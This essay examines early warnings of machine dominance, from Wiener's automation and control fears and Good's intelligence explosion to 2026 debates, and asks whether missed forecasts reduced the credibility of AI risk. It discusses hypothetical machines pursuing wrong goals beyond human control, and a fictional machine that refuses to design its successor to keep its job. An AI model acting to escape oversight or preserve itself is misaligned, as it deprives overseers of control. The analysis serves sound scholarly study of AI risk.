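# Early Warnings of Machine Dominance and the Later Credibility of AI Risk

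## The question and what would count as an answer

Since the late 1940s, well-known scientists and engineers have publicly warned that machines would displace, overtake or rule people. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote about automation and jobs. Decades later, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk spoke about the survival of the species. Over the same period, other researchers, often optimistic ones, predicted the year by which a machine would think as well as a person, and many of those years have passed. Anyone who now argues that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity (a possibility called AI risk) is addressing an audience that has heard similar claims before.

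Such arguments often meet disbelief. A common explanation is that people have warned of machine takeover for decades and been wrong, so people take such warnings less seriously today. Versions of this explanation came up repeatedly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic over the danger and Evan Hubinger, who works there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10% or more. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, wrote of a tech timeline "littered with apocalyptic warnings". The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, described AI as the latest in a series of alarms that runs from gas warfare and nuclear war through the rise of Japan and China to terrorism. A few months earlier, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gave a similar list that included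 overpopulation and nuclear winter, but conceded that each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves its own evaluation.

The explanation packs three questions into one:

1. Were the warnings wrong on their own dates?
2. Did anyone later hold the misses against AI risk?
3. Did that change what editors printed, what funders paid for or what governments enacted?

People can dismiss AI risk even if no AI forecaster has been wrong. On 21 September 2026, President Trump wrote that "the same people" who had said global warming would kill everybody in twelve years were now saying it of AI, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He named none of them, and his reason for dismissing AI risk was a supposed failed forecast on another subject. Walker (2026), in *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*, rejected the premise that the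 climate fears were a hoax. Not everyone shared Trump's view of AI risk either. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reported that laboratory staff, American lawmakers and the EU all called for limits earlier that month, in the same week that Trump said he had no concerns about extinction.

### Alarms, forecasts and promises

Lists of failed AI predictions tend to mix alarms, forecasts and promises. An alarm is a public warning that machines will harm, displace or rule people, with or without a date. A forecast states that something will happen, by a date or with a probability, and the predicted event may be welcome. A promise comes from someone who intends to build the thing and often wants money or customers. One statement can be more than one of these. Only a statement with a deadline can fail, and a broken promise about a product is poor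 evidence of how well people judge danger.

Household robots show how failed promises get mixed with failed warnings. Cappelli (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, recalls that the 1964 World's Fair in New York showed robots taking over the housework, and that the exhibits then ran at Disney World for thirty years with the same message. The robots never came, and Cappelli sets this against today's alarm, but the Fair had presented them as a benefit. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, moves from loss of control and vanishing jobs to Bill Gates's assurance in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and to Musk's assurance that a man would walk on Mars within ten. "None of that has come to pass," Jones writes. Gates and Musk set deadlines, but Jones gives none for the loss of control.

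An anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), is more careful, because it gives the year each statement was made and the year it was due, and lists open entries separately from failed ones. But only one of its eighteen entries from 2017 or earlier predicts ruin for humanity in general. In that entry, from 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that soon after superhuman intelligence arrives, "the human era will be ended". Two others are plainly promises. Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure his son would not need a driving licence, and Mark Zuckerberg described a goal for his own company.

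Some of the Archive's verdicts are also questionable. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and the Archive marks him wrong because the number of radiologists grew, which doesn't show whether deep learning outperformed them. The entry for the investor Masayoshi Son closes in 2018 because of a remark about IQ tests, although in the same quotation he gives the singularity (the point after which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable) thirty years to arrive.

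The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon is constantly quoted as predicting that machines would do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. The Archive dates the line to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. The line is a bold forecast about technology and hardly a warning about displacement. In context, Simon also expected people to keep the advantage in jobs that require adapting to rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

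I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, is harder to classify. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He wanted such a machine built soon, even though this proviso sounds like an alarm. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) points to the first sentence of the same paper, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building one early.

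### The cases

The table classifies remarks and not people, since somebody may give a date on one occasion and leave it out on the next.

| Speaker | Year | Claim | Kind | Deadline | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener | 1950 | The automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour | alarm | none in this remark | undated |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | forecast | 1978 | missed |
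| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | forecast | 2000 | missed |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI substantially solved "within a generation" | forecast | about 1997 | missed |
| Marvin Minsky (as quoted in *Life*; he denied it) | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | forecast | 1973–1978 | missed |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | forecast | about 2010 | missed |
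| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence, then the end of the human era | alarm | 2023 | missed |
| Kevin Warwick | 1997 | Machines dominate people | alarm | 2050 | open |
| Nick Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI in the first third of the century | forecast | 2033 | open |
| Bill Joy | 2000 | Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology endanger the species | alarm | none | undated |
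| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2001 | Self-improving AI "going critical" | forecast | 2005–2020 | missed |
| Hugo de Garis | 2005 | A war over godlike machines kills billions | alarm | late this century | open |
| Stephen Hawking | 2014 | Full AI could end the human race | alarm | none | undated |
| Elon Musk | 2014 | AI is probably the biggest threat to human existence | alarm | none in this remark | undated |
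| AI Futures Project | 2026 | An intelligence explosion begins | forecast | 2027 | open |

Good's and Minsky's wording comes from the originals that Muehlhauser quotes. The reading of "a generation" as thirty years comes from the Archive, as do the dates for Moravec, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The newest row relies on jefftk. Wiener's remark is still quoted, and Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*, presented it as foreshadowing the displacement of human labour.

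Seven of the fifteen remarks are misses and seven are alarms, but only Vinge's is both. This small, hand-picked set can't show how often alarms fail in general, but it does make the popular version of the story look odd. Most of the famous people who got a year wrong were looking forward to the event, or at least weren't raising an alarm about it, while most of the famous alarms gave no year or gave one that hasn't arrived yet. An undated alarm deserves no credit for avoiding a miss, and a listener may fairly give it less weight because no date could count against it.

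A prediction can also miss by being premature, meaning it is right about the event but sets the date too early. In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997.

### Four tests

Credibility here means how far an audience believes a speaker or an argument, as seen in what the audience says, funds or enacts. Suppose the deadline did pass without the prediction coming true. To show that AI risk then lost some credibility as a result, we should establish four things.

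1. Later sceptics cite the miss.
2. The discount follows the deadline and does not precede it.
3. Dated alarms fare worse than undated ones.
4. Rival explanations do not suffice.

To count, a citation of a past failure has to be fairly specific. A columnist who writes that people have always said this sort of thing may or may not have a particular failure in mind. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) appeared under the line that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. But Ball's complaints in the article are about other things, such as a probability that seems "plucked out of thin air", and the forecast Ball ridicules is a hopeful one, that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

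The order of events matters because AI had doubters from the start. The 1970 *Life* article that credited Minsky with a forecast of three to eight years also reported that many computer scientists thought talk of machine autonomy was "cybernetic hoopla". None of the article's forecasts had had time to fail. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the methods of AI research in 1965, when Good's deadlines were still ahead. These early doubts can't have been a reaction to the failure of those forecasts, although a later failure may have strengthened them.

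Dated and undated alarms are hard to compare because alarms that give a date also tend to be stated with certainty. Mueller cites Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller judges that this undercut Morgenthau's credibility as the years went by, even though Morgenthau named no year. If Mueller is right, the damage came from Morgenthau's certainty, so a fair comparison has to hold certainty constant while the date varies. Mueller also writes that if humanity is still here in ten years, few people will even notice that the AI warnings failed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that failed warnings weigh heavily on public opinion. Experiments on false alarms can help show how people react in general, but not what happened in a particular case.

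Four rival explanations recur. One is the lack of a known mechanism. Jones asks exactly how the extinction Coxon warns of might happen, and finds no answer. Another is commercial interest. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) ties such predictions to the industry's demand for investment capital, and Pitcher suspects that the scare stories are profitable.

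The third explanation is politics. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) attributes Trump's hostility to the race with China, a booming stock market and his liking for data centres as monuments to growth. Basu adds that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley already believed the panic was manufactured, and does not cite missed AI deadlines as a cause.

The last is the resemblance to science fiction. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk to web developers, calls the computer that takes over the world a "staple scifi trope", then examines the argument premise by premise. Good had noted the same association in 1965, before any of his deadlines had passed.

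These reasons usually occur together, so no single case will separate them cleanly. A rough check is to remove the failed prediction from a sceptic's text and see whether the conclusion still holds. The conclusion of Basu's account of Trump holds without it. Mueller's essay is mostly a list of past alarms, so not much of it would be left.

### How far a miss should lower trust

We need historical evidence to tell whether people discounted AI risk, but we can calculate how much they should have discounted it, at least in a simple case.

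A listener hears a forecaster she knows nothing about, and gives even odds that he is informed. She thinks informed forecasters are right by their deadline 40% of the time and uninformed ones 10%. (Dating inventions is hard, so even the informed mostly miss.) Picture a hundred such people, fifty of each sort. When the deadlines pass, 30 of the informed have missed and 45 of the uninformed. Of the 75 who missed, then, 30 are informed, and her trust in any one of them drops from 50% to 40%. Each further independent miss multiplies the odds by the same factor, 0.6/0.9 or two-thirds:

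odds of "informed" after *n* misses = (2/3)ⁿ

That gives 31% after two misses and about 23% after three. Her confidence in his next date falls less, from 25% at the start to 22% after one miss and 17% after three. A hit would change her estimate far more than a miss, because it multiplies the odds by four. After three misses, a hit would bring her back to 54%.

These figures are only illustrative, and the result depends mostly on how often she expects a good forecaster to be right. If she expected 90% instead of 40%, one miss would take her trust from 50% to 10%. Much of the disagreement over old predictions may come from people assuming different values for this number. A miss will greatly reduce the trust of someone who thinks experts ought to know when a machine will arrive, but it will barely affect someone who thinks nobody can know.

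The word "independent" matters too. In 1959, Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, in 1965 as the end of the century, and in 1970 as about 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates have passed, but they come from one man revising the same view, so counting them as four separate failures would overstate the case.

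A warning that gives a low probability, such as 10%, loses little credibility when nothing happens. Mueller jokes that after a quiet decade the people who said 10% will claim to have been 90% right. A listener who was evenly split between believing them and believing someone who said 1% should move only from 50% to about 48% after that decade. Mueller is right that such a warning is hard to prove wrong, but this is also true when the 10% is an honest estimate.

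All of this concerns dates, but Good's argument for danger doesn't depend on one. He argued that if a machine can design machines better than its designers can, machine ability will climb quickly, and people will stay in charge only if the machine lets them. The year 2000 passed without testing that argument. A listener who has worked through the reasoning herself has little reason to doubt it because Good got the date wrong. Someone who accepted the danger on his word has more reason for doubt, because she is relying on his judgement in general. A long run of missed predictions does suggest that the machine is harder to build than people thought, which makes the danger less urgent even if it is no less real.

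Trusting one forecaster less because another was wrong requires a further assumption, that the two share whatever caused the error. If the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that they do, three misses by one forecaster lower her trust in a second, untried one from 50% to about 36%. If the two have nothing in common, her trust should stay at 50%. The assumption is sometimes reasonable. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a well-known collection of 65 AI forecasts came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one writer's series of interviews. The futurists talked to each other constantly, so one person's miss is some evidence about another's method. Trump makes the same assumption about climate campaigners and AI researchers when he says "same people", but he offers nothing to support it.

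## Norbert Wiener and the automation alarm, 1949–1966

Norbert Wiener gave two warnings about automatic machines, one about jobs and one about control, which later writers often conflate. He thought automatic factories would throw huge numbers of people out of work, and he gave rough dates for this. He also thought people might give a fast machine the wrong goal and fail to stop it in time. He gave no date for that, so only the jobs warning could be proved wrong when its dates passed.

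### The jobs warning

Wiener put his plainest forecast in a letter of August 1949 to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. A large industrial company had asked Wiener whether it should go into automatic controls. He knew that the right technical advice was to build a small, cheap, fast computer that would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, drive the moving parts, and use feedback on their position to correct itself. Only the program would change from one plant to the next, so a manufacturer could mass-produce the apparatus, and it would lead to "the factory without employees".

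Wiener thought the resulting unemployment could only be disastrous with industry organised as it was. He guessed that a critical situation would arise "in some ten to twenty years", that is, by 1969. If a war pulled workers into the armed forces, he thought large-scale unemployment might come within two years.

Wiener turned the company down, but he didn't expect his refusal to stop anybody, because the ideas were "very much in the air". He offered to back the union if it either started making the machines itself and kept the profits for labour, or tried to suppress the whole idea.

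He was a little more careful in print. Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954), wrote that the timing was largely an economic matter, on which he was no expert. His rough estimate was that the new tools would need ten to twenty years "to come into their own", or less than five if the United States fought a major power such as Russia. Then he described what would follow. An automatic machine works on a slave's terms, and anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept the same terms. Owners would install the machines wherever they promised a quick profit. The unemployment would make the Depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". (The slave-labour remark carries no date of its own, but it comes two pages after the estimate.)

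Wiener allowed for exceptions. He didn't expect such machines in the corner grocery or garage, and he thought the variety of farm labourers' work gave them some protection. In the revised edition he added that he had since attended two big meetings with business managers, had found many of them aware of the danger, and no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as before.

### The control warning

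Wiener (1960) stated the warning about control most fully in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which *Science* printed from a lecture he had given the previous December. He began by attacking the common belief that a machine can only produce what people have put into it, so people can always step in and change what it does.

His counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights for pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them, and that their tactics could be quite unforeseen.

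Wiener next argued that a machine could get ahead of people through speed alone, even if it was no cleverer than they were. If it acts faster than they can follow, they may not understand what it did until the job is finished, like a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. An off switch doesn't solve this, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are.

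Wiener also warned that a machine might be given the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production could bankrupt its owner with unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped the machine six months earlier. An army might train a machine on war games whose rules for winning leave out something the country cares about, and the machine might then win by those rules while sacrificing the nation. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better make certain beforehand that its goal is the one they really want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

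The article also contains a weaker argument. Wiener wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". As machines improve, he argued, the rule of machines foretold by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler comes nearer. Unlike the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner told it to do, the intelligent slave stops obeying. Wiener's only support for this claim was an analogy with Greek philosophers enslaved in Roman households.

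The only dated forecast in the article came from some of Wiener's friends, who thought a machine would play master chess within 10 to 25 years. Wiener said he was no chess expert and would not venture such a prediction himself. He also expected that "for a long time at least" the brain would stay better than the machine at some level.

Wiener had held the core of this view since 1949. According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, the *New York Times* asked him that year for an essay on the coming machine age, and he wrote in his second draft that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. The paper never ran the essay, but disbelief was apparently not the reason. The editor wanted to merge the two drafts, and Wiener thought that too much trouble. When the *Times* printed a long excerpt decades later, io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted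 The Computerized World We Live In* praised its "uncanny accuracy".

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the company's checkers program, so he was the sort of programmer Wiener had in mind, one beaten by his own program. He replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints the central passage. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what someone put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. In Samuel's view, anyone who denies this must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

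This argument is a good reply to Wiener's comparison of the machine to a clever slave. A program that beats Samuel at checkers does not want to be free of him, and Wiener gave no reason to think a better program would.

Samuel's argument doesn't answer Wiener's bottle factory example, because the owner could go bankrupt even if everything Samuel wrote were true. The owner intended maximum production, the machine derived subsidiary intentions from that, such as running all night, and the warehouse filled up. Everything the machine did followed from what the owner had put in. Wiener's genies make the same point. They are dangerous in the stories because they take wishes literally, and a machine can do that without magic.

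Wiener and Samuel disagreed mainly about whether the person who writes the rules can foresee what they will lead to. Samuel had a good answer for checkers, which Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* for *Fortune*. Samuel said the program wins because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds a plodding analysis that would take a person years. It knows nothing that a person couldn't know. But his explanation supports Wiener's point about speed, because if checking a decision takes years and the machine acts in seconds, nobody will check it in time.

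Samuel accepted that machines would one day program other machines and even design more powerful ones. He thought people would stay in control anyway, because they would first have to show the machine how to do these things, which would require understanding more than the machine did. This argument hasn't held up well, since developers now train AI systems on data to do many things for which nobody could write out the rules. Samuel allowed one exception, that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, but he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

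By Burck's account, Samuel also thought that in twenty years or so businessmen might talk problems over with computers almost as they did with other employees. That would have been about 1984, when computers could not yet do this. So the best-known critic of Wiener's alarm also got a date wrong, in his case by expecting too much of computers too soon.

### How the headlines hardened it

Newspaper stories tended to leave Wiener's conditions and hedges out of their openings. On 18 August 1950, a few days before *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out, the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* opened a story with "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will" and presented this as a noted scientist's prediction. The full article, reprinted on the blog Afflictor, is fairer than its opening. It gives the rough estimate of ten to twenty years and Wiener's hope that the machines might bring leisure and culture.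 The reporter was even milder than Wiener about the terrible depression, writing that it would come only if the nation misused the machines. In the book, Wiener called it "perfectly clear" that competition with the machines would bring it about.

Businessmen took Wiener seriously. About three years after he first became known for cybernetics, TIME's *Science: Come the Revolution* described him as a prophet with an audience of hard-headed businessmen, many of whom agreed that the revolution had already begun. The magazine also printed another man's estimate that intelligent machines would replace about 7.5 million workers in ten years.

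Wiener's interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, which U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, shortly before his death, is easy to misread. Asked whether there was a danger that computers would get the upper hand, Wiener said there was, "if we don't take a realistic attitude", and he blamed intellectual laziness and the worship of gadgets. He said that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, it would be suicide and not murder. He called talk of thinking robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to the machine. When asked whether machines might learn more than man, he said "certainly not for a long time, if ever". He was much less reassuring about jobs, and answered "They will" when asked whether machines would take away a lot more of them.

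Two of Wiener's remarks in the interview mention a decade. He made one when asked whether machines were becoming more sophisticated and smarter. He said they were, and that developments unknown to the public made many people believe "this is going to happen within a decade or so". He was talking about more sophisticated machines, but under that headline a hurried reader could take the remark as a forecast of superhuman machines by 1974, roughly the opposite of what he said on the next page.

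The other remark was a real forecast. Biologists had begun to suspect that the brain stores memories in nucleic acids, the substances that genes are made of, and Wiener guessed that computers would use something similar within the next decade or so. They had not done so by the mid-1970s, so the forecast was wrong. But it would be odd to count it as a failed warning, because he called it a hunch and it was about a component. When the interviewer pressed him on what such a computer could do, he said that any answer would be "hopelessly premature".

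Twenty-first-century retellings go further than the headlines did. Pessimists Archive recounts the 1960 article, the missing essay and the fears about jobs, then concludes that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true". That is fair about mass unemployment but not about control, where Wiener had said only that the danger grows as machines improve and that people should be careful about the goals they set. Freethink's reprint of the piece, *AI doomerism isn't new*, calls him "the original alarmist" in its headline.

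### The Triple Revolution

Wiener died in March 1964. That month, a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that made the alarm about jobs far more political. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) took its name from upheavals in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the 1960s word for automation that joins computers to self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum is about cybernation.

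The printed version lists 34 signatories with their occupations, and only two, Louis Fein and Alice Mary Hilton, appear as consultants on computers or automation. It describes the chemist Linus Pauling as a Nobel peace laureate. The other signatories included the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the socialist leader Norman Thomas, the civil-rights organiser Bayard Rustin, a retired general, a car worker and two members of Students for a Democratic Society. They could speak with authority about poverty and politics, but few had special knowledge of what computers would be able to do, so the memorandum's failure is weak evidence about the judgement of people who did.

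The signatories argued that people get their share of what the economy produces mostly by holding a job. If machines produced more with fewer workers, people without jobs couldn't buy the goods, so the goods would go unmade and still more people would lose their jobs. The signatories wanted to encourage cybernation rather than slow it, and to break the link between jobs and income by giving every individual and family an adequate income as a right.

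They backed this with statistics. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% so far in the 1960s, and it was about 15% for teenagers and 30% for black teenagers. They thought the true number of unemployed was over eight million, rather than the official four million, because many people had given up looking for work. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960. Of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 "through its own efforts".

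That last figure is the most striking and the least reliable. The signatories also wrote that well over half of the new jobs were in the public sector, which would allow for far more than 200,000 private ones. The figure evidently excludes private jobs that depended on government spending. The period they chose also includes two recessions.

The signatories set no deadline, writing that "no responsible observer" would try to describe the exact pace of the change. But they expected the change to compel radical measures "in the very near future", and they predicted unprecedented disorder if the country failed to adopt policies like theirs. They also thought it was a mistake to assume that the government could keep the existing system going by reducing unemployment to a minimum, and this belief was soon tested.

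Lee White, a lawyer on the president's staff, replied on 6 April. He thanked the committee, promised "thoughtful consideration", and listed what the administration was already doing, including a commission on technological change. Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, had asked Congress for that commission on 9 March. The committee welcomed it in their own letter, dated 22 March (White's reply gives 19 March), so the memorandum could not have prompted the request.

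The idea was older than the memorandum. Senator Jacob Javits had introduced a resolution for a presidential commission on automation in July 1963, according to the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), and other senators followed with bills in November and January. In the May 1961 speech in which he proposed a moon landing, President Kennedy had also asked for a programme to retrain workers whose skills automation had made obsolete. Unemployment that month was 7.1%, and politicians took the jobs alarm seriously because many voters were out of work.

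Modern Age, a conservative journal, counted over five hundred newspapers and magazines that had run something on the memorandum within a year, but not all of the coverage was friendly. In October 1964 Burck dismissed the committee in *Fortune* as one of the "offbeat groups" that noisily spread the fear of mass unemployment.

### What the commission found

Congress set up the commission in August 1964. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, Thomas Watson Jr of IBM, and Walter Reuther, who had received Wiener's letter fifteen years earlier. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them.

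Experts disagreed about why so many people were out of work. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) divides them into expansionists, who blamed weak demand for goods and services, and structuralists, who blamed automation. Reuther took a position between the two and moved towards the structuralists as factory jobs disappeared. In February 1966 the commission sided with the expansionists.

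Its reasoning, in National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), is mostly arithmetic. If each worker produces more every year, the economy needs fewer workers for the same output. If the labour force also grows, the economy has to find work for the newcomers too. Shorter working hours help a little. So to keep unemployment steady, output has to grow at roughly this rate:

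growth needed = growth in productivity + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours worked

The commission expected productivity to grow by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9% in the years ahead, while hours kept falling slowly, as they had been by 0.3% to 0.4% a year. Output would therefore have to grow by a little over 4% a year just to stop unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4% a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment in that period. Productivity growth had increased from 2% a year before the end of the Second World War to 3.2% after it, but much of the difference came from farming. Outside farming it went from 2% to 2.5%. The members saw no "sharp break" in technical progress and didn't expect one in the next decade.

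Employment data supported their view. Unemployment was 5.1% when Congress passed the law and 4.0% when the commission finished its report. It was 3.8% by the time the report came out, according to Conversable Economist, an economist's blog. The least educated gained the most. In 1965 the rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If machines had made unskilled workers unemployable, the rate for the least educated should not have fallen. The commission summed up its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

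The test was imperfect. The chairman credited the fall to tax cuts and other fiscal policies from early 1964 onwards, but he also said the war in Vietnam would probably push unemployment lower still. The Triple Revolution group had argued that military spending was one of the few things sustaining employment, so they could have cited the war years as support. Even so, 4% unemployment is hard to reconcile with an industrial system that was "no longer viable".

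The commission still recommended that the government act as employer of last resort and put a floor under family incomes, which was close to the memorandum's proposals. It reported that the number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964, and that many of those who left had ended up in urban ghettos. Five members, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency.

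### What later writers did with the miss

By 1970, the warning about jobs had proved wrong, and the depression that was supposed to come with automation never arrived. The machines came later than predicted, but not absurdly late. A reader commenting on a 2016 post on the linguistics blog Language Log pointed out that General Motors put its first robot on an assembly line in 1961 and that Fiat was advertising a car "built by robots" by the end of the 1970s.

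Some later sceptics cite this failure explicitly. The clearest example is the Language Log post *AI panics*, which sets Wiener's estimate of ten to twenty years beside a speech about AI that Stephen Hawking gave that season. The blogger calls Wiener's warning credible, but says the point of quoting it is his "radical underestimate of the time scale", and that current forecasters make a similar mistake about human-like conversation. The post shows the risk of using Wiener's miss to discount later claims about AI, since within about seven years of its publication language models were holding fluent conversations with millions of people.

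Other writers use the failed prediction only against new warnings about jobs. Ronald Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*, quotes the letter to Reuther (which he dates to 1948) and observes that the mass unemployment did not occur. The economist at Conversable Economist wrote in 2014 that he brings up the 1964 commission when he meets people who expect technology to destroy American jobs. They usually reply that this time is different, and he admits that nobody can prove it isn't. In a 2016 article, the writer Martin Ford conceded that the 1964 prediction had failed before he gave his own warning about automation, which suggests he expected readers to hold the old failure against him.

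But much of the disbelief dates from before Wiener's forecast failed. Samuel published his refutation in 1960, when even the earliest date in Wiener's range had barely arrived. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck dismissed the Triple Revolution group while unemployment was still about 5%. After the deadline had passed, Samuel (1981) wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that the automatic factory was "still not fully realized". The failed forecast gave him a new argument for what he had believed for twenty years. He also pointed out there that in 1952 Wiener had made the opposite mistake, thinking computers would never be much good at storing and processing information.

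Wiener gave a dated warning about jobs and an undated one about control. Among people who worry about AI risk, the dated warning has done worse. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, written as part of a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk, calls his jobs forecast naive in hindsight but treats his fears about control as a parallel to the institute's own. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* also finds a "strong overlap" between those fears and present worries. Among hostile readers, Samuel attacked the undated warning, and Pessimists Archive counted both as failures. The two warnings differ in much more than their dates, so comparing them can't show much about whether dates make a speaker less credible.

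Wiener gave a specific time scale in his letter to Reuther and again in his book. One commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post said he could find no such time scale, and made this part of his defense of Wiener.

The same post also argues that Wiener ignored how an economy adjusts, which is a better reason to doubt the jobs warning than its date. When machines make one product cheaper, people can move to making something else, and the commission's figures show this happening on a large scale once demand was strong enough. That objection would have been a good one in 1949, before any deadline, and it applies to any new forecast of mass unemployment, whatever year it names. It isn't conclusive, because machines that could do everything an average person can do, for less than that person's wage, might leave no other work to move to, as the reader who missed the dates also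 argued. The objection also doesn't apply to the bottle factory, because full employment in 1966 isn't evidence about whether people can stop a fast machine that is pursuing the wrong goal.

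## I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and the British funding cut of 1973

In December 1958, a year before Wiener's lecture on automation, I. J. Good gave a talk at IBM's research centre in New York State on machines modelled on the brain. Near the end, he went further than Wiener ever did. In the written version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) argued that once somebody designs a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, it can design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this led to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled it, so people should give them "the aim of serving human beings".

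Good also predicted when this would happen, which Wiener never did for his warning about control. Other researchers gave dates too, mostly for advances they were looking forward to. In 1973 British AI research lost much of its funding, a loss often attributed to the failure of predictions like these.

### The argument for an explosion

Good made his argument most fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he based on talks from 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far surpass people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, each machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would be left far behind. People would then not need to invent anything else, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

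Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but that depends on how hard each improvement is. If each machine designs one that is 10% better, after fifty rounds the latest machine is more than a hundred times as good as the first. But if the easy improvements come first and the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no machine ever gets more than about 21% better than the first. We can't tell from Good's definition which of these is closer to the truth. Even in the slow case, though, the first machine already far surpasses everybody at everything, so people still have to worry about controlling it.

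Good answered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden, who had edited an early British book on computers, raised the second objection on television in 1962. He said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the price.

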